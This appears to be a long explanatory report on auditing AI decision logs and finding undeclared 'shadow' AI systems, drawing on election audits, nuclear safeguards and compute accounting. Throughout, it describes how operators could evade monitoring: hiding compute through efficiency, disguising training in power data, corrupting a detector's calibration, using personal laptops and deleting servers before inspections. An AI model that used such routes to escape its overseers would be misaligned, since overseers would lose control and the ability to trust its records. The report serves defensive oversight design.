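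*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that two models can fit the observed lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. It concludes that researchers who cannot justify an assumption about the unseen cases should not publish an estimate. The assumption that the lists are independent is particularly hard to justify when an operator is suspected of hiding decisions, since anyone who keeps a decision out of the log will probably try to keep it out of the auditor's other sources too. The auditor can still report the estimated total as a likely minimum if there is good reason to think that the lists overlap more than independent lists would.

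### Treating missing items as the worst case

An auditor will sometimes pick an item and be unable to check it. Election auditors have a strict rule for this. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they read randomly drawn paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't get that evidence, they count every ballot. They draw the sample using a manifest, which lists the containers of ballots and the number in each. The manifest can be wrong, so the auditors might look for the 142nd ballot in a container and find only 140.

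*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) proposes that when election auditors draw a ballot that is missing, they treat it as the ballot most damaging to the reported result, such as one with a valid vote for every losing candidate. Bañuelos and Stark prove that doing this only for the missing ballots the auditors draw keeps the risk of confirming a wrong result below the limit chosen in advance. *MERGE* (2024), a later design for voting at remote locations, uses the rule for paper ballots that are delayed or lost in the post.

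The rule also works when the manifest omits ballots, if the auditors know the maximum number that voters could have cast. If the manifest lists 22,371 ballots and voters could have cast at most 24,000, the auditors draw numbers from 1 to 24,000 and treat any number above 22,371 as a worst-case ballot. If the unlisted ballots could change the winner, Bañuelos and Stark recommend investigating the gap.

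For a decision log, an auditor following the worst-case rule would count a sampled decision as an omission whenever the operator cannot produce its entry. Suppose the auditor samples 300 payments and finds entries for 294. The operator explains that it lost the other six entries when it moved its files to a new system. If the auditor accepts this and drops the six payments, the sample shows no omissions and the omission rate appears to be below about 1%. Under the worst-case rule, the estimated rate is 2%, and it could be as high as 4%. The PCAOB has a similar rule for tests of a company's controls, under which auditors should ordinarily count an item they cannot check as a failure.

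The auditor could treat gaps in a numbered log the same way. If a gateway has assigned 12,100 numbers but the log has only 12,000 entries, the auditor would sample from all 12,100 and count each missing number it draws as an unapproved action. The operator would then gain nothing by losing an embarrassing entry. An honest operator with unreliable storage would also get a worse result, but could avoid this by keeping backups.

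An auditor can count an entry as missing without accusing the operator of breaking a rule. In the teaching case where the firm lost an hour of its authorisation server's record, Zhao warns that reporting a violation would be a mistake, because the permission may have existed, and would instead report the lost record as a separate fault. An auditor can do that and still use the worst case to calculate how high the omission rate might be.

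The main difficulty in applying the rule to decisions is finding an upper limit on their number. The number of registered voters gives an upper limit for ballots, and a gateway's counter gives one for the requests that passed through it. Nobody has an equivalent number for decisions made by private message. Bañuelos and Stark doubt that any method would help without such a limit.

### Weighting by stakes

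A simple random sample gives a $50 refund the same chance of selection as a $1 million contract. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they cannot justify accepting any sampling risk, and to sample the rest. An auditor might therefore check all the largest contracts and a small share of the others.

When there are too many large contracts to check them all, the IAEA's method can help the auditor decide what share to check. The method is designed to detect the loss of a given total amount of nuclear material, which a plant could take from a few large items or many small ones. Suppose the auditor wants a 95% chance of detecting $10 million of unlogged contracts, and the bank's records show 1,000 contracts worth $1 million each and 99,000 worth $10,000 each. Hiding $10 million would require leaving ten large contracts or 1,000 small ones out of the log. The IAEA's formula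 gives a sample of 259 large contracts and 297 small ones. A simple random sample of 556 contracts would have only about a 5% chance of including at least one of ten missing large contracts.

The operator might divide the omissions between the groups, hiding five large contracts and 500 small ones. Each part of the sample would then have about a 22% chance of finding none of the omissions in its group, but the chance that both parts would find none is still about 5%. The IAEA worked through three ways of dividing 1,500 kg of missing uranium among seven groups of items, and the chance of escaping detection was below 5% each time. An operator that knows the sampling plan therefore gains little by spreading its omissions across groups.

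The method requires the list that the auditor samples to show the stakes. A bank's records show the price of a contract, but there may be no outside record that shows how important a change to a model's training is. An engineer could also describe a major change as routine maintenance.

### Unannounced timing

If the firm knows that the auditor will examine contracts from March, it can log everything in March and use its private messaging account for the rest of the year. The auditor should therefore wait until a period has ended and the firm has sealed its log before choosing to examine that period. Sampling contracts from the whole year is better still, because if the firm used the account only in June, an auditor who picked three months at random would have a 25% chance of including June.

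Surprise matters most for evidence that disappears, such as messages on staff phones, where even a week's notice could ruin the sample. But an unannounced visit can reveal only what exists that day, and staff who have already moved their conversations to a different app might have nothing on the phones the auditor inspects.

### Planted test cases

The auditor can also create events and look for them in the log, as the Dutch tax authority's staff did with FSV. For example, people working for the auditor could pose as customers and ask the firm's agents for refunds. The auditor knows what each agent did, and therefore which entries the log should contain. If the log has entries for all 60 planted refunds, the omission rate for similar requests is below about 5% by the rule of three. If some entries are missing, the auditor knows when and how the agents handled those requests, which can help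 to find the fault.

Software that loses real entries will probably lose planted requests too, but planted requests are less useful for detecting decisions that people choose to hide. A sales team that uses a private account only for customers it trusts would send a planted request from a stranger through the gateway, so the test would miss the hidden decisions. Staff might also recognise a test, so planted requests need to resemble ordinary ones in size, wording and timing.

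Planting can also test the auditor. With the firm's permission, an employee could arrange 20 harmless contracts outside the log without telling the auditor which ones. If the auditor found 12, the detection rate for contracts hidden in that way would be about 60%. The auditor could use that figure to judge how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing, although people with a serious reason to hide a contract would probably hide it more carefully. Zhao outlines a broader test but has not yet carried it out. It would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records and checking whether auditors reached the correct verdict, including "undecidable" where appropriate.

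### Careless omission and selective concealment

Sampling measures accidental omissions well. Suppose a software fault loses 2% of log entries at random. A sample of 300 payments has a 99.8% chance of revealing the fault, and the share of entries missing from the sample is a good estimate of the overall share. It may also be a reasonable estimate for decisions that moved no money, because the fault does not depend on what a decision was about.

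When people choose what to omit, the missing decisions are unlikely to resemble the rest. If a manager hides five decisions and makes sure that none leads to a payment, an auditor cannot find any of them by checking bank payments, even by checking every one.

Police killings provide some evidence that omissions depend on who controls the record. *Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compares neighbouring US counties and finds 46% more underreported police killings where law enforcement can certify the cause of death. Officials had most often classified these deaths as homicides in undetermined circumstances. An auditor who sampled only deaths labelled as police killings would have missed them, even though they were on record. Sampling from all homicides and investigating the cause of each sampled death could have revealed them, but would have taken much more work.

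Auditors need to know why entries are missing as well as how many. The PCAOB tells auditors that finding fraud ordinarily requires them to consider wider implications than finding an error does. Suppose one contract in a sample of 300 has no log entry. If a crash lost the entry, the auditor can estimate that about 0.3% of entries are missing. If a manager told an agent to bypass the gateway for that customer, the auditor can no longer rely on that estimate and should examine everything the manager handled, including decisions that would never have appeared in the bank's records.

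## Accounting for the resources a hidden system would need

A hidden AI system may leave no trace at any bank, customer or model provider, but it still needs hardware to run on. If an auditor knows how many AI chips an operator has and how much computing its declared work required, a large surplus of computing capacity needs an explanation. Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades to look for missing plutonium.

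### Material unaccounted for

For each part of a nuclear plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 850 kg and ends the year with 147 kg. The formula gives 3 kg unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but the gap could also come from the small errors in every measurement of plutonium in tanks, pipes and waste. If the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is unremarkable. An inspector who raises an alarm at 3.3 kg will wrongly accuse an honest plant 5% of the time and have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 6.6 kg, or 3.3 standard deviations.

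The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, because it cannot rule out that a state could make a weapon from that amount. The plant in the example is small enough for the inspector to detect such a loss. At a plant ten times larger with the same percentage error, the smallest loss the inspector could reliably detect would be 66 kg, enough for eight weapons. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the same problem at large reprocessing plants, where accounting alone could not detect a loss of 8 kg over a year. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras.

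### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at the plant to check this declaration.

Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples gave more than one date, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The plutonium it had shown the inspectors also didn't match the waste, so there was probably other plutonium it had not declared. According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA asked to see what appeared to be waste stores, and North Korea refused.

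The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, but they did show that the declaration was false, even though its figures might have balanced. Computing leaves no comparable residue. A chip that was used for undeclared work is physically the same afterwards as one that sat idle, so an auditor needs a meter that was running at the time.

### Chip-hours unaccounted for

A *chip-hour* is one chip's time for one hour. The equivalent balance for a data centre is:

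unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − idle chip-hours − chip-hours explained by declared work

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this kind of check *compute accounting*. The time the declared work took is the hardest term to estimate, because a chip may perform from less than 1% to about 90% of the operations it is theoretically capable of, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming.

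One method is to assume that the operator works efficiently. Suppose a laboratory declares enough work to keep its chips busy all month at 40% of their theoretical speed, and the auditor accepts 40% as efficient. If the laboratory's engineers secretly reach 44%, they can finish the declared work in 91% of the time and use the other 9% for undeclared work without leaving a gap in the balance. The auditor could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest laboratory that reaches only 40% could then explain just 80% of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such laboratories technical help to become more efficient.

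An auditor can also estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use, but the energy per operation varies with the precision of the numbers, the amount of data moved to and from memory, and the chip's speed and temperature. Training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so the auditor also has to limit how much repetition the operator can claim.

The auditor can also check whether a chip's power use or network traffic has the pattern expected from the declared work. This avoids having to estimate the number of operations from electricity use, but the operator might be able to do the declared work faster while keeping its usual pattern.

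### Which measurements exist

| Measurement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking serial numbers | In use for US export controls |
| Chip-hours billed by cloud providers | Providers have the data; audits of it are a proposal |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Meters exist; researchers have tested the detection of hidden training in simulations |
| Current probe on each chip | Tested on single chips |
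| Recording all traffic in and out of a data centre | A design that nobody has built |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Researchers have tested methods, but faked records remain a problem |
| Tracking every chip from the factory | A proposal; researchers have traced most chips to an owner |
| Finding hidden sites from satellite images | Possible for large sites |

Even a count of the chips can be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they smuggled servers to China and put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas for inspectors to find. An inspector adding up chip-hours would count such a replica as an idle server while the real one ran elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works.

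Power measurements are promising for finding hidden training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Software that had learned only the patterns of declared work (answering requests and idling) detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with that work. It took a median of three seconds to detect them and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator could make the software miss one kind of disguised training completely by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold.

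A meter for a whole data centre is easier to install and to protect from the operator. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. They still detected at least 87% of these runs within a day, and small-scale tests suggested that the operator would need roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model this way.

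Neither test shows that an auditor could find a system that makes decisions, because the hidden work in both was training. A shadow system that answers requests on chips already declared for that purpose would probably have the same pattern as the declared work, and it has no regular rhythm that a meter could detect.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and the auditor later picks hashes at random and has a secure facility check the data behind them. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of including at least one misreported record. The checks could reveal even small undeclared systems if the facility could recognise an undeclared decision among millions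 of ordinary requests. Decisions that take effect inside the data centre, such as changes to a laboratory's own training software, might never pass through the device.

All these measurements apply to known data centres. To look for hidden ones, an auditor can start by comparing the total number of AI chips in the world with the number whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect that many of the rest can be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 shadow systems with 100 chips each.

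Searching for data centre buildings works only for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A system with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and uses about 100 kilowatts, like many ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think searchers could rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner were actively hiding it.

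### A month on 100,000 chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (100,000 × 24 × 30), and that the error in the auditor's balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 720,000 chip-hours. The 1% figure is optimistic, since Kimpson and colleagues note that temperature changes alone can shift training speed by 1–2% over a day.

A shadow system that runs on 100 of the chips all month uses 72,000 chip-hours, a tenth of the standard deviation. As with plutonium, the auditor can reliably detect only a gap of at least 3.3 standard deviations. That is about 2.4 million chip-hours, or 3,300 chips running all month.

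The number of decisions a system could make below that limit depends on the model. AI models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter, meaning every adjustable number that the model uses to process it. Suppose a decision takes 100,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters:

100,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^16 operations

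If a chip performs 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the decision takes 67 seconds. One chip can make about 1,300 decisions a day, and 100 chips about 130,000.

| Hidden work | Chip-hours | Compared with the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10^25 operations | 9.3 million | 13 times as large |
| A 100-chip shadow system for a month | 72,000 | One tenth |
| Decisions on 500 contracts | 9.3 | About 1/78,000 |
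| Five decisions about a model's training | 0.09 | About 1/7,800,000 |

The training run in the table is about as large as those behind the most powerful models of 2024, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). It uses as much computing as 500 million decisions. Even if the chips made decisions ten times more slowly, the 500 contracts would need only about four days of one chip's time.

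Adding up the balances over many months helps if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out while the hidden work accumulates. If the laboratory spread the large training run over two years, the auditor would still have a better than 80% chance of noticing. But finding the 100-chip system with 95% probability would take about 90 years. If the auditor's estimate is wrong in the same direction every month, adding more months won't help.

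Compute accounting is a very poor way to look for hidden decisions, though it is a good way to look for large hidden training runs. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they note that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

### Using the accounts to check changes to training

Compute accounting can still help the two laboratories check compliance with an agreement about approving training changes. The accounts would not reveal the few minutes of computing behind a decision, but they could show that a laboratory had declared all its large training runs. An auditor could then look for unapproved changes in those runs.

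*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that laboratories let inspectors examine the training they do on monitored chips, including all the code. An auditor could compare successive versions of the code, data and settings, and check that each difference has a log entry. This comparison would reveal even a single line that an engineer changed without approval, though making the change used almost no computing.

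The laboratory might submit false code, so the auditor would also have to re-run random parts of the training on trusted chips and compare the results. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake records that pass this test, and list better defences as an open problem. The laboratory could also test ideas on a small secret cluster before using the monitored one. The log would then include the approval of the final change but omit the experiments and decisions that led to it.

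### Invoices, accounts, staff time and data

The 500 unapproved contracts are much easier to notice in a smaller account. Suppose the firm buys access to a model by the token and each contract uses 100,000 tokens. The 12,000 approved contracts used 1.2 billion tokens and the unapproved ones used 50 million, which is 4% of the tokens on the bill. If the provider also has copies of the individual calls, the auditor can match them to log entries instead of estimating.

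Cloud invoices are also more exact than power measurements because providers count the chip-hours they sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers already collect this information for commercial reasons, along with data on power and network use. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 100 chips for a month would cost $144,000, which an auditor would probably notice in the firm's accounts, but the computing for all 500 contracts would cost only about $19.

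Staff time is more useful for checking the approvals in the log than for finding decisions made outside it. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 12,000 approvals need 2,000 hours. A firm whose reviewers worked only 500 hours on contracts can't have reviewed them all properly. But an agent that sends 500 contracts without approval uses hardly any staff time. A secret training project is different because it may need many engineers, and their unexplained hours could reveal it.

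Data access may be the most useful of these checks for decisions about people. To assess a loan or job application, a system has to read the applicant's information. If the database records every time a file is opened, an auditor can look for a logged decision to match each one. People open many files for other reasons, but the auditor can investigate a sample of those without a match. This check doesn't depend on how much computing the decision used. Its main weakness is bulk copying. Once someone has exported the data, as staff did with the Dutch tax authority's fraud list, anyone with the copy can make decisions without opening the original.

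### Rented and personal devices

A salesperson could avoid most of these accounts by using a personal laptop. A laptop that performs 5 × 10^12 operations a second and runs a model with 10 billion parameters could make the decisions on all 500 contracts in under three days, and the firm would receive no invoice. If the salesperson already knew the customers' details, the firm's database would record no access either. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, and a registry of data-centre chips would not include the laptop.

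Rented chips leave more evidence, but the auditor has to know which providers to check. An operator could rent through another company or divide the work among several cloud providers so that no single bill looked suspicious. A regulator could ask every large provider for its records, but it would also have to find out who was behind each customer. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring large payments for AI hardware and note that buyers could use shell companies to avoid this.

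Personal devices are a much smaller problem for large training runs, because training a leading model takes far more computing than a few laptops can provide. But a firm can decide on contracts, or a laboratory can decide to skip a safety test, using a single undeclared laptop. Checking the declared computers more accurately wouldn't reveal that laptop, just as accounting at Iraq's declared nuclear plants did not reveal its separate weapons programme before 1991.

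## Inspecting for systems that were never declared

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly visited the nuclear plants that a state had declared and checked the material there against the state's accounts. To uncover Iraq's separate weapons programme, they had to decide for themselves where to look. An auditor needs similar powers to find an *undeclared system*, one that the operator has not disclosed to the auditor.

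### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and appeared to be meeting all its obligations, as the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) points out. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors with much wider powers.

During the first inspection, from 14 to 22 May 1991, the team spent most of its time in and around the Tuwaitha research centre, verifying what Iraq had declared in April, according to the IAEA. It also made one short-notice visit to Tarmiya, which the UN commission for disarming Iraq had chosen. Overhead images from other states then led inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraq was keeping equipment it had removed from Tarmiya. Iraq obstructed them, and gave way only after the head of the IAEA came to demand access. On 7 July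 it declared programmes to convert and enrich uranium, and called them peaceful.

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq denied any work on weapons until the seventh inspection, in mid-October. Inspectors with extraordinary legal powers had therefore needed five months to get an admission. The account they got was incomplete, and Iraq released much more information after Hussein Kamel, a senior general, left the country in 1995. The inspectors had also needed the images, because their right to enter any building was of limited use unless they knew which ones to enter.

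### Correctness and completeness

The IAEA later wrote that the whole community had been wrong not to accept that verification must include ways to detect a state's attempts to deceive. In February 1995, the agency's director general asked its Board of Governors to confirm that inspectors should verify that states' declarations were both correct and complete. The proposal, quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), aimed for "maximum assurance" that states had no undeclared nuclear activities. In March, the Board agreed to design the system to verify both correctness and completeness, but settled for "credible assurance".

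A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has no other material. These two properties correspond to occurrence and completeness in a decision log.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors new powers to check completeness. Events in South Africa and North Korea also contributed to it, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory. A state that accepts the protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can then use two methods to look for anything the state left out:

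- **Complementary access** lets them visit places beyond the usual inspection points, generally with 24 hours' notice. For a building on a site they are already inspecting, two hours can be enough. They may go to check that a site has no undeclared material, or to resolve an inconsistency in the state's declarations.
- **Environmental sampling** means wiping surfaces with a cloth and having a laboratory look for particles of uranium or plutonium. About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. If a plant has declared enrichment only up to 5% and a cloth picks up particles at 60%, either the declaration is false or the particles came from somewhere else, perhaps on second-hand equipment.

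In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### States without a conclusion

The IAEA's strongest finding about a state, called the *broader conclusion*, is that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement (the standard agreement covering all of a state's nuclear material) and the protocol in force, and the IAEA reached this conclusion for 75 of them. Its findings for all 182 states with a comprehensive agreement were as follows.

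| Situation in 2024 | States | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in force, evaluation finished | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Protocol in force, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| No protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Old version of the agreement for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | Nothing |

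According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), the following year the IAEA again reached the broader conclusion for 75 of 138 states with the protocol and was still evaluating the other 63.

Most of the other states are not under suspicion. The IAEA has not finished looking for undeclared activities in many of them, and in states without the protocol it lacks some of the access it needs. According to the IAEA, the old agreement for states with little nuclear material suspends both their duty to provide a first report on all their material and the IAEA's right to verify it. Ukraine has the protocol and cooperates, but the IAEA could not verify some of its declared material in 2025 because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. The IAEA found nothing there to suggest a weapons programme.

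An inspector's inability to reach a conclusion can also be a warning. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) expresses "grave concern" that the IAEA could reach no conclusion about material at key Iranian facilities, including highly enriched uranium. Iran had declared that material but was not cooperating with attempts to verify it.

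An auditor of decisions could report in the same way, with one finding on the declared systems and another on whether there are others. The second finding would normally start as "undecidable", and the auditor would give the reason, because an unfinished search means something different from refused access. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement that a thorough search found no sign of undeclared activity, so it would not meet Zhao's standard of a verdict that is never wrong.

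### The same powers over decisions

Suppose a regulator's auditor is examining the firm and doesn't know about the sales team's private messaging account. Four powers modelled on those of nuclear inspectors would help the auditor find it.

The auditor could choose which offices to visit and which staff to see, and tell the firm only on arrival. Otherwise, the firm could present its most careful team. The visits have to include offices with no declared AI system, because an undeclared system is more likely to be there. The auditor should make some choices at random, and can base the rest on evidence such as an insider's report or a busy week with few approvals.

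Tracing a recent outcome back to its origin is the nearest equivalent to environmental sampling, because the auditor starts with something the hidden system produced:

1. The auditor asks several customers for the latest contract they received and picks one from the past few days.
2. The customer's copy of the message shows which account sent it. The account is not on the firm's list of systems.
3. The auditor has the sales team open the account, and finds an AI agent connected to it.
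4. The agent's settings show which model it uses. The auditor asks the model's provider for a record of the agent's calls and looks for an approval of each contract.

Matching only a sample of contracts against the log would give the auditor an estimate of how many entries were missing. Tracing one unlogged contract back to the account could lead the auditor to the other 499. The contract should be recent, because the account may delete old messages and staff may forget how they handled a particular customer.

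In an AI laboratory, the auditor could pick a recent change to the training code and ask which experiments justified it and which machines they ran on. To hide a test run on a secret cluster, an engineer would have to invent an experiment on a declared cluster, whose records could contradict the claim.

An auditor can look for undeclared systems without first finding a suspicious decision. The auditor compares the operator's list of systems with the programs on staff computers, the access roles in the operator's login system, the passwords and keys the operator holds for outside services, and its expense claims. Anything in use but missing from the list needs an explanation. The access roles for the Dutch tax authority's fraud list would have needed one.

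Interviews can reveal decisions that leave no record, such as a manager telling an engineer in person to skip a safety test. The auditor could ask each person separately to describe the last decision they made, including what they used when the approved system was slow. Differences between their accounts would suggest where to look next. Managers should not be in the room, and staff who disclose something need protection. People can still lie or agree on a story beforehand, so interviews are better for finding records to check than for proving that none exist.

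### What software does not leave behind

Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Long after Iran had demolished most of the buildings at Varamin, inspectors found uranium particles there from work that the IAEA dates to the early 2000s. Software leaves traces on disks and in providers' records, but the operator can overwrite a disk, and a provider may keep its records for only a few weeks.

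The 24 hours' notice that nuclear inspectors give would also be far too long for a shadow system. Dismantling an enrichment plant takes much longer than a day, but an engineer can delete a cloud server in seconds or copy a system to another country in an afternoon.

If each unannounced visit has a 10% chance of finding the system, independently of the others, twelve visits have a 72% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9^12). But if a call from reception always gives the sales team time to delete everything, no number of visits will find it.

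The auditor should therefore secure the evidence before announcing the visit. A regulator with the legal power could order the firm's cloud host to copy the firm's disks and account records first and notify the firm afterwards. If the firm then deleted a server, the auditor would have both the copy and evidence of the deletion. This works only for hosts the auditor knows about.

Software is also easier to inspect than a nuclear facility in some ways, because an auditor can search a million files remotely and make an exact copy to study later.

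### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The levels indicate how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's findings, and therefore how much the auditor has taken on trust. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026. The estimates for levels 3 and 4 assume large investments soon.

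| Level | Access | Methods | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, plus a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, and interviews with key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and decisions, and staff across the company | Repeating some of the company's tests, and comparing its policies with its practice | Early to mid-2026 |
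| 3, high | Years with all models, training data and relevant internal messages, and authority to examine any decision | Continuous monitoring, and reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous access to every part of the company, including its physical sites | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams | Possibly late 2027 |

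The levels differ most in how they deal with hidden systems. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they gather their own evidence, but they assume the parts they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues say that a level 2 audit cannot detect shadow systems or undisclosed training runs. A level 3 audit should find most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, unless someone has compromised the monitoring.

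A company can pass an audit at the lower levels because the auditor looked only at its best-behaved system. Brundage and colleagues call this *portfolio blindness*. A laboratory has many systems besides its public chatbot, such as research models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. An auditor might correctly find that people approve every important action the chatbot takes, while an internal agent the auditor didn't examine changes training code without approval. A reader who took the finding as a description of the whole laboratory would be badly misled. In 2026, outside reviewers found a gap of this kind at OpenAI, whose monitoring of its AI agents had left out a whole class of runs. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

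Level 4 is meant to rule out deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. It would combine several methods from earlier sections, including tamper-evident logs throughout the company's computers, hardware attestation and accounts of computing use. Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. They would visit sites and interview staff at short notice, and employees could claim rewards for reporting computing that was missing from the accounts. The audit teams would share no tools or suppliers, so that one fault could not mislead them all, and other specialists would attack the verification methods to look for weaknesses. Governments would probably have to be involved.

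Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to detect shadow systems and even "relatively small" hidden jobs, but this is a goal, since they judge level 4 infeasible at present. The goal is more plausible for large hidden systems than for individual decisions, which need hardly any computing. Of the level 4 methods, interviews and rewards for insiders seem the most likely to reveal such decisions.

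### The audits promised for 2027

Six US companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
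- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under voluntary commitments, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings, so a company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract with one.

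The audits will therefore cover controls rather than decisions. An auditor might confirm that a laboratory's monitoring works on every model it covers, without learning that managers had approved a training change by private message. None of the deadlines is for listing all the company's systems or searching for unlisted ones. An audit that starts from a company's existing controls resembles a nuclear inspection before 1991, when inspectors started from the plants a state had declared.

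However, the accord could allow unannounced visits and searches for undeclared systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House's statement describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which could cover both. A company that wanted its audit to be convincing could write those powers into the contract and let somebody else choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor who hopes for more work has a reason to avoid awkward findings.

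### Managed access

Operators have good reasons to resist inspections this intrusive. A search for a shadow system could expose trade secrets, customers' data and employees' private messages, and a visitor might steal a model. Nuclear inspectors face the same objection at plants with commercial or military secrets, and the Additional Protocol deals with it through *managed access*. The state may limit what inspectors see to protect sensitive information, for example by covering equipment or switching off screens, but the limits must not prevent inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that the location has no undeclared material or activities.

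Much of this would work for decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices, and showing the most sensitive material to only a few of them under strict confidentiality agreements. Companies considering a merger already use *clean rooms*, isolated environments where a separate team studies confidential information. To inspect a salesperson's phone, a neutral specialist could search it for customers' names and give the auditor only the matching messages. The auditor would learn whether the salesperson had used the phone to agree contracts, without seeing messages to the salesperson's family.

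Managed access also lets a dishonest firm hide things. If the firm decides what is too sensitive to show, it can include its private messaging account. The auditor should therefore first choose what to inspect, and if the firm objects, it should have to offer another way to answer the auditor's question. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes, and would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a firm refuses access without a good reason. But mediation takes time, and software can be deleted within minutes. The firm could immediately give a neutral party an encrypted copy of the disputed data, and argue afterwards about who may read it.

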